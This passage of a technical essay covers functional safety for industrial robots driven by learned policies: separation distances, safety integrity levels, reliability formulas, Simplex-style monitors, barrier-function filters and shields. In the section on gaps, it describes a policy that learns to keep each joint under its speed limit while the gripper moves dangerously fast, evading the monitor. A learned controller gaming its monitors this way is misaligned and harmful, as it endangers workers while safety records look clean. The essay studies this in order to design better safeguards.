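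Published distances vary widely, mostly because stopping times differ. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a distance of about 800 mm for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s, using a stopping time of 0.4 seconds from the manual. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) allows 0.1 seconds for reaction and 0.43 seconds for stopping, and the person alone covers 0.85 m in that time. It derives the stopping time largely from the robot's maximum deceleration.

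*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m for the larger UR10e, before allowing for C and the uncertainty in the person's position. However, its example has the arm stopping from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds and 50 mm. An arm braking evenly from 5 m/s would travel 250 mm in that time, which raises the total to 0.44 m. The 50 mm figure would fit an arm braking from 1 m/s.

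None of these three examples uses a filmed or timed stop of the arm. Ding and colleagues measured their stops with synchronised video, and the slowest took more than three times as long as the fastest. A person at walking pace would cover 0.48 metres during the fastest stop and 1.6 metres during the slowest.

Better tracking can shorten the distance a robot must keep from people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate the regions the person and the robot could each reach in the next moments. The robot may keep moving as long as it could stop before the two regions meet, which lets it work with people only about 0.2 m away. These methods need continuous measurements of the person's pose, so a missed detection matters more than it would with a wider separation.

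### What the distance depends on

The separation formula contains no term for the policy's objective, and retraining the policy doesn't change how fast people walk or how far they can reach through the curtain.

Retraining the policy can change the stopping time. An arm takes longer to stop when it is moving faster or carrying more, and the policy controls both within the machine's limits. A reward for boxes per hour favours high speeds and, if the gripper allows it, lifting two boxes at once. If the brakes then have to stop 60 kg instead of 45 kg with the same force, braking takes 0.53 seconds instead of 0.4, and a person walking towards the arm gets 21 cm closer before it stops.

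The engineer therefore needs the longest stopping time that the machine's limits allow, whatever the policy usually does. According to Pilz, designers who measure T take the highest of ten measurements. If they interrupted the policy at ten random moments, and the slowest stops occurred at one moment in twenty, they would record none of those stops about 60% of the time. It is better to measure T with a test program that drives the arm at its speed limit, fully loaded and in the posture that is hardest to stop.

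Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan, because stopping midway through an action can itself create risks. For the box-stacking arm, this test might reveal that a stop sometimes leaves a box balanced on the edge of the pallet.

Computing time should be estimated as cautiously as braking time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* states that reaction times must include the software's worst-case running time and the effects of hardware faults. A camera system that usually responds in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 must be treated as taking 300. Stopping times can also grow as brakes wear, and OSHA recommends checking stopping performance and safety distances periodically.

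ISO 13855 also assumes that the person is at least 14 years old and walks or reaches towards the machine. It excludes running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover the 928 mm from the curtain in 0.23 seconds, at which point the arm could still be moving at about 1.3 m/s. The sensor also has to detect the person, which is harder if it relies on a learned model, and every part of the stop chain has to work when needed.

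Finally, the separation distance protects people from the arm but not from objects it throws, which are outside the scope of ISO 13855. If the policy released a box horizontally at 2 m/s from a height of 1.5 m, the box would land about 1.1 m away, beyond the light curtain, where a person could be standing without having triggered a stop.

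## Safety integrity levels and what they promise

Light curtains, safety controllers and brakes all fail occasionally. If one has already failed when somebody walks into the box-stacking cell, the separation distance doesn't protect that person. Functional safety therefore grades each safety function by how rarely it may have a dangerous failure, meaning one that keeps it from acting when needed. A light curtain that stops the arm for no reason has also failed, but that failure interrupts production and doesn't count against the grade.

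IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, PL a to PL e. A level applies to a single safety function, from its sensor to its brakes, so it is strictly incorrect to call a whole robot "SIL 3".

### Choosing a level

ISO 13849-1 uses a risk graph to set the required level, based on how serious the injury could be, how much time people spend in danger, and whether they could avoid the harm. A serious injury is irreversible or fatal.

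| Injury | Time in danger | Level if people could avoid the harm | Level if they hardly could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of Norwegian lecture notes, applies the graph to a circular saw that must stop when somebody opens its door. The blade can kill, and operators open the door regularly to remove metal shavings, but they can see the blade and have room to step back. The stop function therefore needs level d.

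The box-stacking arm can also kill, and people enter its cell several times a shift. Whether they could avoid being hit depends partly on the controller. Pilz lists the operator's skill and the speed of the moving part among the factors that affect avoidance. If the engineer decides that workers could hardly avoid an arm whose path keeps changing, the required level rises from d to e. ISO 10218 already requires level d for all but the lightest robots, so the risk graph changes the requirement here only if it gives e.

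IEC 62061 uses points instead. The designer rates the severity from 1 to 4, then adds separate scores for exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the difficulty of avoiding harm. At the highest severity, a total of 5 to 10 requires SIL 2 and anything above 10 requires SIL 3. Short visits several times a shift score 4, and harm that people could rarely avoid scores 3. Rating a dangerous movement as "possible" adds 3 more, for a total of 10, which requires SIL 2.

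If we cautiously assume that a policy will eventually make any motion the motors allow, the probability is "very high", which scores 5. This brings the total to 12, so the function needs SIL 3. Five is the highest score on the scale, so a policy with a worse objective would not raise the requirement.

### What each level allows

The standards measure failure in one of two ways, depending on how often a safety function is called on to act, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. For functions with at most one demand a year, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD), because a failed function harms nobody until the next demand and they want to know how likely it is to have failed by then. When demands are more frequent, a dangerous failure can lead directly to an accident, so engineers use the frequency of dangerous failures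 per hour (PFH).

| SIL | PFD | PFH (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures (years) | Matching PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 | b and c |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | d |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | e |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 | none |

The boundary between PL b and PL c is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. PL a covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per hour and has no matching SIL. IEC 62061 doesn't allow SIL 4 for machinery. Lundteigen suggests this is because people work so closely with machines that human error would cause dangerous faults more often than SIL 4 permits.

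The reciprocal of the PFD is the risk reduction factor. A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails on one demand in 200, so accidents are 200 times rarer than demands.

An ordinary control system also prevents some accidents. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* explains that the process industry's usual method for allocating risk reduction gives such a system credit for a factor of ten at most, because a larger claim would put it on a par with a real safety function. The system gets no credit for events that it causes itself. A policy with a misspecified objective causes the dangerous movements itself, so by this rule the safety functions have to supply all of the risk reduction.

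### Failure rates, tests and second channels

Manufacturers often state a part's mean time to dangerous failure. If the rate of dangerous failures is constant, it equals one divided by this time, so a mean time of 100 years corresponds to 0.01 failures a year. This means that about one in 100 such parts will fail dangerously each year during their service life, not that each part will last a century.

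Diagnostics can detect some of these failures as they happen, for example by checking that a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) opened when the controller switched it off. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. A part with 0.1 dangerous failures a year and 90% coverage has 0.01 undetected dangerous failures a year, the same as a part that is ten times as reliable and has no diagnostics. The designer may count a failure as detected only if the machine then goes to its safe state, or if someone can repair the fault before the next demand.

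An undetected failure stays hidden until the next test or the next demand. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives the PFD from this. Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests. The probability that a single channel has failed by time t after a test is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

as long as λt is small. It rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so its average is

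PFD ≈ λT/2.

With λ = 0.01 a year and a test every year, the PFD is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band.

If we add a second, identical channel that can stop the machine on its own, the probability that both channels have failed by time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3, or about 0.00003. In theory, the second channel makes the function's average probability of failure 150 times lower.

In practice, some causes disable both channels together. Lundteigen's examples include two valves with the same undersized actuator, and two pressure sensors that technicians calibrated with the same faulty procedure. The usual model assigns a share β of each channel's failures to such causes, typically 1% to 10%. The PFD is then

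PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

The second term treats the shared causes as a single channel, because redundancy does nothing against them.

| Arrangement (λ = 0.01 a year, yearly test) | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.005 | 200 |
| Two channels, β = 0 | 0.000033 | 30,000 |
| Two channels, β = 1% | 0.000083 | 12,000 |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.00053 | 1,900 |

At β = 10%, shared causes account for 95% of the PFD, so a third channel of the same kind would barely reduce it. Making the two channels less alike would help more.

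For frequent demands, the corresponding two-channel formula is

PFH ≈ ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ,

and here too the common-cause term usually dominates.

A control system needs more than good reliability figures to earn a level. According to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a PL depends on component reliability, diagnostic coverage, software, measures against systematic and common-cause failures, and the "category", which describes how the parts are arranged. Categories B, 1 and 2 have one channel, while categories 3 and 4 have two so that a single fault doesn't disable the safety function. Category 4 also requires diagnostic coverage of at least 99% and protection against faults that build up unnoticed. In Lundteigen's summary of the standard, only category 4 reaches PL e.

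IEC 62061 has a similar rule. If people open the saw's door once a minute, as Lundteigen assumes, a switch and a single contactor together have a PFH of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is low enough for SIL 2. The standard still requires a second contactor, because only 85% of the contactor's failures are harmless or detected. With the second contactor, the PFH falls to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

### A worked example: the Siemens emergency stop

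Ding and colleagues reproduce a calculation that Siemens published for an emergency stop. It divides the function into the same three stages as their protective stop. The button has two contacts, and the controller compares their signals. The controller's share of the PFH is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. Two contactors then cut the power, and the controller monitors both.

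| Stage | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Level | PL e | SIL 3 |

The stages' failure rates are added because the function fails if any stage fails. A rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years. That would be in the SIL 4 band, but PL e is the highest level in ISO 13849-1.

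The two columns describe the same hardware. Their totals differ by a factor of 1.7, but the contactors look five times worse under IEC 62061 and the button nearly eight times better. Such figures can show that a design is well inside a band, but their second and third digits mean very little.

The calculation also starts only when somebody presses the button, so it leaves out the chance that nobody presses it in time.

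### When the controller creates the demands

The people who enter the box-stacking cell largely determine how often the light curtain has to act, but the speed monitor's demand rate depends on the controller. A hand-written program might exceed the speed limit only when something breaks, perhaps once in ten years. A policy rewarded for boxes per hour might exceed it every week, and the rate could change each time the engineers retrain it.

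Suppose the speed monitor is the single channel from above, with λ = 0.01 a year and a yearly test. To keep the sums simple, assume that every demand it misses injures someone, and that technicians then repair it. With one demand in ten years, the accident rate is the demand rate times the PFD:

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 accidents a year.

For weekly demands, the same multiplication overstates the accident rate. It gives 52 × 0.005 = 0.26 accidents a year, which would be right only if nobody repaired the monitor after the first accident. With repairs, each failure can cause at most one accident, so there can't be more accidents than failures.

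The general formula follows from the time that a failure stays hidden. If the monitor fails with time u left until the next test, and demands come at random at a rate D, the chance of at least one demand before the test is 1 − e^(−Du). The failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so averaging over u from 0 to T gives

accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)].

When demands are rare, the accident rate is close to D × λT/2, the demand rate times the PFD. As demands become frequent, it approaches λ. Weekly demands give 0.0098 accidents a year, and hourly demands give just under 0.01, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Raising the demand rate from one in ten years to one an hour, a factor of almost 90,000, makes accidents only about 20 times as frequent.

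The same monitor is in the SIL 2 band when demands are rare, but narrowly misses it and falls in the SIL 1 band when they are frequent. The standards switch from PFD to PFH at one demand a year, although nothing special happens at that rate. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls this distinction "somewhat arbitrary" and shows that the average PFD also depends on the demand rate when demands serve as tests.

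Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, show the problem with using PFD when demands are frequent. In their example, a valve that protects a gas flare system may miss at most one demand a century. With 2 demands a year, this requires a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) and 3.6 tests a year. With 20 demands a year, it requires a PFD of 0.0005 (SIL 3) and 36 tests a year. They consider so many tests unrealistic and expect the testing itself to wear out the equipment. The same limit expressed as a PFH is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at any demand rate.

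PFH is therefore the better measure for any safety function whose demands come from a learned controller. Using it means assuming that a demand always arrives soon after the function fails, so the engineer doesn't have to predict how often the policy will misbehave.

Redundancy can hide a failure even when demands on the safety function are frequent. If one of two contactors has welded shut, the other still stops the arm, so the stop appears successful. The controller has to check each channel separately to find the fault.

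The other is wear. Lundteigen takes a contactor for which 10% of samples fail dangerously within 2 million operations. Its mean time to dangerous failure is

2,000,000/(0.1 × operations per year).

This is nearly 55,000 years if it operates once a day, but 57 years if it operates once a minute for 16 hours a day. A policy that keeps triggering stops can therefore raise λ itself. But a stop that needs a manual reset also interrupts production, so staff would probably deal with such a policy long before the contactors wore out.

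### Gaps in the safety function

The limit of one accident per failure applies only to random hardware failures, because replacing a part doesn't cure a systematic one.

Suppose the designers of the speed monitor overlooked a situation that accounts for one demand in a thousand, and the monitor never responds to those demands. If D is the demand rate, this gap causes accidents at a rate of D/1,000, which grows with D without limit.

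| Demands | Accidents a year from random failures | Accidents a year from the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| One a year | 0.0037 | 0.001 |
| One a week | 0.0098 | 0.052 |
| One an hour | 0.0100 | 8.8 |

With a hand-written program that makes one demand in ten years, the gap causes one accident in 10,000 years and might never be discovered. It would cause one every six weeks if demands came hourly. The warehouse would shut down the cell after the first accident or two, but someone would already have been hurt.

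Training can also increase the share of demands that fall in the gap. For example, engineers might limit the speed of each joint but forget to limit the speed of the gripper. Whenever a joint goes too fast, the drive stops the arm and the policy loses reward. The policy learns to keep every joint just below its limit and to move several at once. If the shoulder and the elbow each contribute 1 m/s in the same direction, the gripper moves at 2 m/s.

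After that, the monitor triggers hardly any stops, so its record looks excellent. But the gripper may still exceed the speed that is safe for people once per box, or 600 times an hour. Stops reduce the number of boxes moved and using the gap doesn't, so training favours movements that use the gap, even if the policy has no intention of evading the monitor.

A higher SIL for the joint monitors would not help, because they have not failed. The engineer has to identify the missing safety function, here a limit on gripper speed.

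### Why software gets a process instead of a failure rate

A faulty program fails only on inputs that trigger the fault, so its failure rate in service depends as much on how often its surroundings produce those inputs as on the program itself.

A monitor's operating record may not carry over when a learned controller starts supplying its inputs. Suppose the monitor's code miscalculates speed when the wrist has turned more than 180 degrees. If the old program never turned the wrist that far, the monitor could run for ten years without an error. A new policy might turn it that far with every box. The ten-year record would be accurate evidence about the monitor under the old program, but almost no evidence about how it would perform under the new policy.

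IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for software development that become stricter as the SIL rises. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* says levels exist partly because engineers can learn little from a PFD or PFH about how to write software, choose tools or organise their procedures. IEC 62061, the machinery version, has requirements for specification, programming tools, modular design, coding, testing, documentation and change control.

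In the standard, the result is the component's systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating expresses confidence that the component is free enough of systematic faults for use in a function of the corresponding SIL. A component needs both a high enough rating and a low enough rate of hardware failures, so a safety controller with a very low PFH but only SC 2 can't implement a SIL 3 function by itself.

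Systematic capability is a judgement about methods, and nobody can convert it into failures per hour. Careful specification and testing surely prevent mistakes, but it is much harder to show that SIL 3 methods leave ten times fewer dangerous faults than SIL 2 methods. The failure rates in the calculations don't show this either. Lundteigen notes that manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their figures because they can't foresee how customers will use their products. She expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor in practice. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits the Health and Safety Executive's 34 incidents, in which the most common primary cause was the specification.

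In the box-stacking cell, these requirements apply to the software in the safety controller and the drives. The policy doesn't need a SIL as long as the safety functions work independently of it. Giving the policy a SIL would also be hard because the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, as IET points out.

### Is a reliable machine a safe one?

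Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In her view, many accidents in complex systems happen while every component works as specified, because the components interact in ways nobody foresaw.

One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer held the controls where they were, so the water stayed at a low flow, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. None of the computer's parts had failed, so more reliable parts would not have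 helped.

Lundteigen gives a simpler example of the same kind, a smoke detector that works perfectly but never detects smoke because someone installed it in the wrong place. The gripper that moves at 2 m/s while every joint stays within its limit is another example.

Defenders of functional safety can reply that the standards don't equate reliability with safety. IEC 61508, as quoted by Egawa and Mariani, defines functional safety as "part of the overall safety". The standards also apply their reliability targets to safety functions, not to the machine's output. A conveyor can deliver boxes reliably and still be dangerous, but people are safer when a monitor reliably stops a dangerous movement. The standards also require designers to identify hazards before choosing any level, and they treat a bad specification as a systematic failure. The reactor's instruction to freeze all the controls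 is the kind of mistake that a good hazard analysis should find.

This reply rebuts the claim that the standards do not address such accidents, but it is a weaker defence of how people use the levels. A hazard analysis can cover only the interactions that the analysts think of, and the standards have no measure of how many they missed. The PFH, by contrast, is precise and easy to compare, so a buyer may take "SIL 3" to describe the whole machine.

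Leveson's objection is stronger for a learned controller than for a hand-written program, because training searches through combinations of movements that no designer has considered. For the arm with the fast gripper, even a SIL 1 limit on gripper speed would protect people better than raising every joint monitor from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

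## An independent monitor over a learned controller

The safety functions described so far each respond to a single condition, such as a broken beam or a joint above its speed limit, but some dangers depend on several measurements at once. Suppose the warehouse puts the box-stacking arm on a carriage that runs along a rail between two pallets, and lets the policy drive the carriage as well. Half a metre from an obstacle, the carriage is safe at 0.2 m/s and about to crash at 2 m/s. A single speed limit low enough for the last half-metre would slow the carriage along the whole rail.

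Engineers handle such cases with a safety monitor, an independent component that checks the machine's state or commands against fixed limits and can override the policy. When it does, a fallback controller takes over. This can be a simple controller that engineers have verified, or one that only stops the machine.

### From Simplex to run-time assurance

This arrangement predates modern learned controllers. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

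The general version is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified one and uses a decision module to choose between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A carriage moving at 1.5 m/s towards an obstacle ten centimetres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the state isn't recoverable because the brakes can no longer prevent the crash. The decision module therefore has to keep the machine in recoverable states. This limits the learned controller's authority without anyone having to verify it, which is the purpose of the arrangement according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*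 (2026).

Unmanned aircraft already have a standard for this kind of monitor. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the approach "run-time assurance". It covers any "complex function" that developers did not build to aerospace standards, including machine learning. Four components surround this function: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a recovery function (the fallback) and a switch. Designers have to show that these four components, but not the complex function, meet the level of rigour required by a safety assessment. According to ASTM, a practical benefit is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

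ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, gives more general guidance. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which describes three architectural patterns:

- **Back-up:** a monitor switches from the learned controller to a function built without AI, which can be as simple as turning off the power.
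- **Supervision:** a function built without AI works out which commands are acceptable and confines the learned controller to them.
- **Redundancy:** several learned models run side by side, and a voter combines their outputs.

Egawa and Mariani reserve redundancy for cases in which designers know neither a back-up nor safe limits. Redundancy does little against a misspecified objective. Five policies rewarded for boxes per hour would all favour the fast style that drops boxes, so a vote among them would not reject it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that replicated learned components are vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, and recommends different algorithms or sensors. However, a different algorithm trained with the same reward would still learn the fast style.

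Designers must also choose what the monitor checks. It could look for inputs unlike the training data or signs that the network is uncertain. The Bureau of Indian Standards text cautions that simple boundaries on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. These checks are also meant for unfamiliar situations, but a policy with a misspecified objective can be dangerous even in a familiar one, so the monitor needs to check what the machine is doing.

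### When to override

The monitor checks the carriage at regular intervals and can't intervene in between. At each check, it has to override the policy unless the fallback could still reach a safe state from the next check, whatever the policy does before then. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes an equivalent test, which predicts what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on.

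Suppose the carriage is moving at v = 1.5 m/s and the monitor checks it every T = 0.1 seconds. The carriage can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s² and brake at B = 3 m/s². The worst command is full acceleration towards the obstacle. Before the next check, this moves the carriage

vT + ½AT² = 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 m

and raises its speed to v + AT = 1.7 m/s. Braking from that speed takes

(v + AT)²/(2B) = 1.7²/6 ≈ 0.48 m.

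The monitor must therefore override the policy if a check finds the carriage within about 0.64 m of the obstacle.

If the carriage is further away than that, then at the next check it will still have enough room to stop, even after the worst command. The monitor repeats the calculation at each check with the new speed and distance, so a carriage that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one.

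The calculation uses the limits of the motor and brakes and the timing of the checks, but nothing about the policy. The monitor would override the policy at 0.64 m whether it was well trained or had learned to ram obstacles, so nobody has to trust the policy's objective.

The monitor must assume the worst command. If it considered only the braking distance at the current speed, it would not brake until the carriage was 1.5²/6 = 0.375 m from the obstacle. Suppose it measured 0.38 m and let the carriage continue. Full acceleration would then leave 0.22 m for a stop that takes 0.48 m, and the carriage would hit the obstacle at about 1.25 m/s.

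Less frequent checks require much more distance:

| Time between checks (s) | Travel before next check (m) | Speed at next check (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Override distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.52 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.70 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.04 | 2.04 |

T also has to include any delay in reading the sensors and applying the brakes. A hard limit elsewhere in the machine can shorten the override distance. If the drives prevent the carriage from exceeding 1.5 m/s, the worst command is to keep going at that speed, and the distance falls to 0.53 m.

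The bound holds only if the physical figures are right. If oil on the rail reduced braking to 2 m/s², a carriage that passed a check at 0.65 m could hit the obstacle at almost 1 m/s. The bound also requires the obstacle to stay still. A person walking towards the carriage at 1.6 m/s would cover 1.07 m before it stopped, so the monitor would have to act when the person was 1.71 m away.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved the safety of controllers for mobile robots using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They required that the robot be able to stop after every control choice the model allowed, so their proofs cover a broad class of control algorithms. For moving obstacles, they proved "passive safety", meaning that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. They also proved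 a stronger property, "passive friendly safety", in which the robot leaves the obstacle enough room to avoid a collision, given assumptions about how quickly the obstacle can react and brake. As they note, a proof can't show that its model is realistic, so it would not reveal the oil on the rail.

After an override, the monitor needs a rule for returning control. ASTM allows control to return once the complex function's behaviour has become acceptable. If the monitor on the carriage returned control as soon as the distance test passed, a policy that kept pushing forward would move the carriage towards the obstacle in a series of jerks. This would wear out the brakes, although the carriage would not hit the obstacle. The monitor could instead keep the fallback in control until someone resets it.

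### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

A command filter makes smaller corrections than Simplex and starts making them earlier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts these gradual corrections with Simplex, which switches to the backup controller all at once.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the condition that keeps h from becoming negative. In its simplest form it is

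dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

Many commands may satisfy this inequality. The filter chooses the command u that is closest to the policy's command u_policy, by minimising

‖u − u_policy‖².

If the policy's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

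For the carriage, a suitable h is the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2B).

If the carriage accelerates at a, then h changes at the rate −v − va/B. Substituting this into the inequality gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

This table uses a speed of 1.5 m/s and α = 4 per second. Negative numbers mean braking.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration the filter allows (m/s²) | Switching monitor (0.1 s checks) |
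|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 2.0 | Policy in control |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.4 | Policy in control |
| 0.64 | 0.27 | −0.9 | Full braking |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | −2.0 | Full braking |
| 0.375 | 0 | −3.0 | Full braking |

The filter starts to restrict the policy at one metre but requires full braking only at the last possible moment. A smaller α would make it intervene earlier and more gently. The inequality assumes continuous correction, so a filter that runs at intervals needs an extra margin, as the switching monitor does.

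Including speed in h matters because a filter that limited commands by distance alone would ignore the carriage's momentum. More generally, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, limits that depend only on the controller's input are usually unsuitable for machines that take time to respond. Simple limits on the output can also be so tight that the learned controller just imitates the limiter, which removes the benefit of using a learned controller.

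### Shields for discrete actions

When a policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, a filter can't substitute a slightly weaker command. A shield instead tests each action and removes the unsafe ones. Suppose the carriage can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or brake at 3 m/s². At 1.5 m/s with checks every 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.64 m before stopping if it accelerates for one interval and then brakes, 0.53 m if it holds its speed for one interval and then brakes, and 0.375 m if it brakes at once. At 0.6 m from the obstacle, the shield removes "accelerate" and lets the policy choose between the other two actions. At 0.5 m, only "brake" remains.

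*Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of training environments for robots that work near people, includes a shield for robot arms. The shield translates each of the policy's actions into a planned movement, then checks one time step of that movement followed by a complete stop. It calculates the regions that the robot and the person could reach, and lets the robot take the step only if both the step and the stop are safe. Otherwise, the robot follows the stop that the shield verified earlier. In one mode, the shield allows contact but first slows the robot to 5 mm/s.

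*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* measures how much such a shield slows the work. The shielded robot covered about 93% as much of its planned path as the unshielded one. A more cautious version, which assumed that any contact might trap the person, covered 82%. The shield's calculations took about 0.4 milliseconds, so very little of the slowdown came from computing and most came from moving cautiously.

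### What filters assume that a plain stop does not

The protective stop at the pallet opening relies on an interrupted beam, a known stopping time and a safe standstill. Many times a second, a filter on the same arm needs the positions and shapes of nearby obstacles, the shape of the arm and its load, and a model of how the arm responds to commands.

The light curtain also stops the arm if it loses power, whereas a filter that loses track of a person detects nothing to avoid and lets the arm continue.

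A filter can also run out of safe commands. Suppose the carriage is moving towards a pallet while somebody walks up quickly behind it. If the carriage slows down, the person may walk into it, and if it keeps its speed, it may hit the pallet. The designer has to decide in advance what the filter does in such cases. A plain stop avoids this problem because it is the only response available, although stopping may not be safe for every machine.

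Using both would make sense for the box-stacking cell. The filter could handle everyday corrections, backed by a conventional protective stop that meets the required performance level. A faulty filter would then cause more stops, but the engineer would not have to rely on the filter to prevent injuries.

### A neural controller on a six-tonne machine

*Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025) tests the back-up pattern on a 6,000 kg wheeled machine. One neural network for each side of the machine converted the desired wheel speed into a motor speed. Each network had learned from a million recorded pairs of motor commands and resulting speeds for its side.

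The monitor compared the actual wheel speed with the desired one. The allowed error started at 0.04 m/s and shrank to 0.02 m/s. If the error exceeded this limit, the monitor switched permanently to an adaptive controller, which is less precise but handles disturbances better. A second layer would shut the machine down if the error exceeded a wider limit.

The neural controller first drove a circle of 6 m radius for 200 seconds without exceeding its error limit. The adaptive controller then drove the same circle and stayed within its own limits when the researchers increased the motor commands by 8%. They tested the combined system on an S-shaped path and increased the commands by 15% after 82 seconds. The neural controller's error exceeded its limit, the adaptive controller took over, and the machine was following the desired speed again about two seconds later. The monitor's reaction time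 is unclear because the paper in one place gives the switch time as 80.001 seconds, before the disturbance.

This shows that the handover can work on a heavy machine, but one handover is far too few to estimate a failure rate. The machine's left side was also moving at only about 0.15 m/s, and none of the three experiments triggered the shutdown.

The monitor can detect a controller that follows its instructions badly, but its main limitation is that it cannot detect dangerous instructions. For example, a machine driving towards a person at exactly the desired speed has no speed error, so the monitor would not react.

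In *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, Heydari Shahna (2025) explains that the design falls back on an adaptive controller because a monitor that shut the machine down whenever it missed a performance limit would often do so when nobody was in danger. The fallback lets the machine keep working, so the design improves availability at least as much as safety.

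### Filters for general-purpose robot policies

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies control robots based on camera images and written instructions. Two teams published filters for these policies in September 2026. Both tested their filters on the VLA policy π0.5 without retraining it to work with the filter.

The safety filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) surrounds the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm with five imaginary ellipsoids. A vision-language model names the object that the robot should avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the filter draws another ellipsoid around it. The filter uses a barrier function to keep the arm's ellipsoids away from the object's. As the object moves, the software tracks it from the movement of points in the image.

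Agarwal tested six patterns of hazard movement in simulation, with 624 task attempts for each. The filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of attempts to 27.3%, while the task completion rate barely changed (62.9% and 61.4%). A collision here means that the hazard moved by more than about a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. The share of attempts in which the robot touched the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. On a real arm, contacts fell from 11 of 16 attempts to 3 of 16.

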